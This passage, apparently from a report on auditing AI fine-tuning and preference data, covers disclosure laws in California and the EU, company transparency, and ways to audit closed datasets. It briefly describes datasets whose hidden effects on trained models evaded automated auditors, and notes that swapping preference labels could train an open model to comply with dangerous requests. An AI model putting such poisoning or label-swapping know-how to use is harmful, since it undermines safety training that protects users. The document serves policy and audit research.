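5. Train a small model on the data, train another on an ordinary dataset of the same size, and ask both a wide range of unrelated questions. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five of the other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion. Among the datasets whose effects all three of their automated auditors had missed, only 53% did, so a clean result from a small model is weakest evidence for the data that is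 hardest to judge by reading.

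## What can outsiders learn about datasets that companies keep closed?

Outsiders can learn roughly where a company's fine-tuning data came from, but usually not which subjects it covers, what instructions the annotators received or which answers they preferred. California and the European Union now require companies to describe their fine-tuning data, but neither requires enough detail for an audit of values.

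### What anyone can audit today

Anyone can download the older preference datasets, such as HH, WebGPT Comparisons and UltraFeedback, and research collections such as PRISM and Community Alignment. An auditor can describe these datasets but has to train a model to see their effects. Olmo 3 is more useful because Ai2 released its data and every stage of its training, so outsiders can trace an effect to its source.

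None of this shows what is in the data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Companies have published less over time

Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The questions included who chose the objectives, how the company trained its annotators and where the prompts came from. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only GPT, Claude and Llama ever received high grades, mostly for documents from 2022 and 2023.

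OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, was the only work in the survey to share its full labelling guidelines. It described 40 contractors, just over half of them in Southeast Asia. It also disclosed that labellers put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Auditors want to know about value choices like this one, but Chalkidis found no such ranking in the documents for GPT-4 or later models.

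Six of the ten questions had no answer for Gemma. Google wrote that it chose prompts for Gemini 1.5 "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases", but didn't list the use cases. The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain whether or how the companies used human-collected data.

Chalkidis suspects secrecy but also suggests more innocent reasons: companies now write more about reasoning and tools, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and models generate much of the data. More recent statements are still general. In its notice on model training, Anthropic says human reviewers evaluate answers on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation and synthetic data among the company's sources. An auditor can't tell from either document how reviewers should weigh safety against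 helpfulness.

### Why HH is a poor guide to current models

HH is the only preference dataset that any of the six projects has published, but it may not represent what companies use. It records choices between answers from Anthropic's early models, and many of its "harmless" answers were bad because both options were bad. Newer models can give annotators better options.

The judges and the scale have also changed since HH. Anthropic moved towards having models judge answers by written principles, and added some non-English feedback for Claude 2. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, more than eight times as many as HH contains, and reported that most of the training data for Llama 3 was model-generated. Meta also used HH to help start its Llama 2 reward models while it collected its own data, so HH has influenced at least one major model, but how much is unknown.

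Companies may not have fixed HH's problems, since Olmo 3's much newer data also contains pairs that reward harmful compliance. The HH audit's percentages don't carry over to other datasets, but it does give a reason to check whether their "chosen" answers are any good.

### What the two laws require

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Section 3111 of the Civil Code, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve items, including sources or owners, the number of data points, copyright, personal information and synthetic data. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), part of a clean-up law also in AGORA, kept the same twelve items.

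Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their copyright, privacy and other rights, but the notice also mentions helping researchers study a model's risks.

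| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Covered, since section 3110(f) counts fine-tuning as training | Covered, since paragraph 13 includes alignment and fine-tuning |
| Topic shares | Not required | Not required, and paragraph 22 rules out any duty to give the exact mix |
| Annotator instructions | Not required | Not required |
| Preference labels | Types of label only, under section 3111(a)(4)(A) | A narrative description of human-labelled data (section 2.6) and the models behind AI feedback (section 2.5) |

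The EU template has another gap that matters for fine-tuning. A company has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a company that trains on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 30 billion tokens. HH has about 85 million, even at a generous 500 tokens per pair, so it is about 350 times too small to need naming. The company would only have to cover it in a general description of its other public datasets. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and legally becomes its provider reports only the data it added, so HH could presumably pass the threshold there. California's law has no such threshold, but its "high-level" wording leaves room for dispute.

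### How companies have complied

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. Its only reference to human feedback is to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI doesn't describe any types of label, although the law lists them among the details to be disclosed.

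The law firm ECJ says that using one summary for everything is arguably contrary to the purpose and text of the law. The blog modelrepublic, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, says Anthropic's disclosure obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law, but also complains that the law requires precision about unimportant details such as dates.

Providers were slow to publish the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Shortly before enforcement began on 2 August, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* (Maynard) counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI hadn't used the EU template.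 Maynard attributes most absences to a rule that gives models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, but that rule doesn't seem to cover Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time.

The threat of fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, probably helped prompt providers to publish training summaries. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since scored 80 summaries and reports problems with vagueness and missing information.

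OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good test of what the form can reveal, because OpenAI filled it in after enforcement began. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, so an auditor can test those models for opinions the new model might have picked up. OpenAI also says it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work. But the summary gives no topic shares, instructions or descriptions of preference labels.

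OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing. It ticks "no" for interactions with the AI model and "yes" for interactions with its other products, but gives ChatGPT and Codex as examples of those products. The "no" may mean only that GPT-6 Astra had no users yet. To judge whether ordinary people's questions shaped the data, a reader would need to know how many of them OpenAI used and at which stage, and the form covers neither.

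### Orr's objection to lists of contents

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that more detailed lists wouldn't solve the problem, because knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why it is there or how anyone could contest it. In Orr's account, developers improvise decisions as they build a dataset and later describe the process as if it had been tidy, so readers can't see that someone could have decided differently. His examples include how companies' web crawlers prioritise pages, and how companies acquire, label and evaluate their licensed and user-generated data.

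HH supports much of his argument. A list of its contents might describe it as 169,000 conversations with preference labels, but the labels are easy to misread without seeing the instruction to pick the *more* harmful answer.

In 2022, Anthropic published the instruction and its reasons for leaving harm undefined, but outsiders didn't know how few of the chosen answers were acceptable until Chehbouni and colleagues read thousands of them. Orr is right that a dataset's contents aren't enough, but outsiders still need them, because even a full account of practices and reasons wouldn't have revealed this problem.

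### The case for keeping data closed

Companies' main legal argument is about trade secrets. In its lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A federal court ruled against the company in March, and Orr reports that xAI is appealing. California's legislators had already softened the bill, which originally required a description of each dataset. ECJ interprets that change as recognition that a company's selection of data can be proprietary.

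Companies have a strong competitive reason to keep complete preference datasets closed, because they are expensive to collect and a rival could train on them immediately. That reason is weaker for instructions and totals; for example, knowing that 2% of a dataset concerns religion wouldn't let a competitor rebuild it.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, because removing names may not protect someone who has described their illness, job and marriage in one chat. But privacy does little to justify withholding synthetic data or annotator guidelines.

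Published safety data could also help people misuse models. Some examples contain dangerous requests and usable answers. Anyone with pairs that rank a refusal above a compliant answer can swap the labels and train an open model to comply. Even a topic table could point attackers to dangerous subjects with few safety examples. A company could reasonably merge those rows in the public version and show the details to vetted auditors. The risk doesn't justify hiding how a dataset treats unrelated topics such as grief or housing policy.

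### What partial access can support

Companies could share information about a dataset without releasing all of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes written descriptions from three forms of access: looking up whether a particular text is in the data, seeing part of the data, and seeing all of it. The paper argues that laws often require descriptions when their goals need access. A lookup service could show whether a company trained on HH, for example, but not what other data it used.

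**Published specifications** let outsiders check a model's answers against the company's stated aims, but not conclude that the training data follows them.

Companies can support claims about what their datasets cover by publishing aggregate topic tables, without exposing any conversation. Cost is a weak reason not to make them. At the price Anthropic's researchers gave for Clio, a table for 2.1 million examples, the size of one Olmo 3 mix, would cost about $1,000. But such a table can't show whether the answers are good.

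**Random samples** fill some of that gap, provided an outsider does the drawing. With 2,000 random pairs, an auditor could estimate a 2% topic share to within about 0.6 percentage points and read the answers too. Rare problems could still escape. If one pair in 1,000 has some fault, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

**Vetted auditors** with access to a closed dataset could do nearly everything that researchers have done with open data, if they also had copies of the model from before and after each training stage. They could work on the company's computers and publish only totals. Other researchers couldn't repeat the work, however, so it matters who picks the auditors and whether the company can block their findings.

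Official powers only partly replace access to the datasets. The European Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But it says its AI Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a company used specific content. Maynard points out that every ticked box is the company's own assertion.

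**Tests of the finished model** need no access to the data and are the best evidence of how the model treats its users. They can't show which dataset caused an answer, because the starting model and the training method affect answers too. They also can't confirm most written disclosures. Shen and colleagues note that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and that its answers can't reveal how much the annotators earned.

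### What a useful disclosure would contain

A company could publish the following for each stage of post-training, without releasing the full dataset.

- The number of examples, the sources of the prompts, and the people or models that wrote and judged the answers.
- The full instructions for human annotators and model judges, with the dates of major changes and the reasons for them.
- The number of annotators, their countries and languages, how often they agreed, and the share of labels from the busiest few.
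- A topic table that counts both examples and words, with a row for examples that fit no topic.
- For contested topics, the stances of the SFT answers, how often paired answers differ, and which side won.
- What the company filtered out, and how heavily it weighted each source in training.
- A random sample drawn by an outsider, with a count of examples removed for privacy or safety and the reason for each removal.

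The instructions and the sample should come first. With both, readers could compare what a company asked for with what it got.
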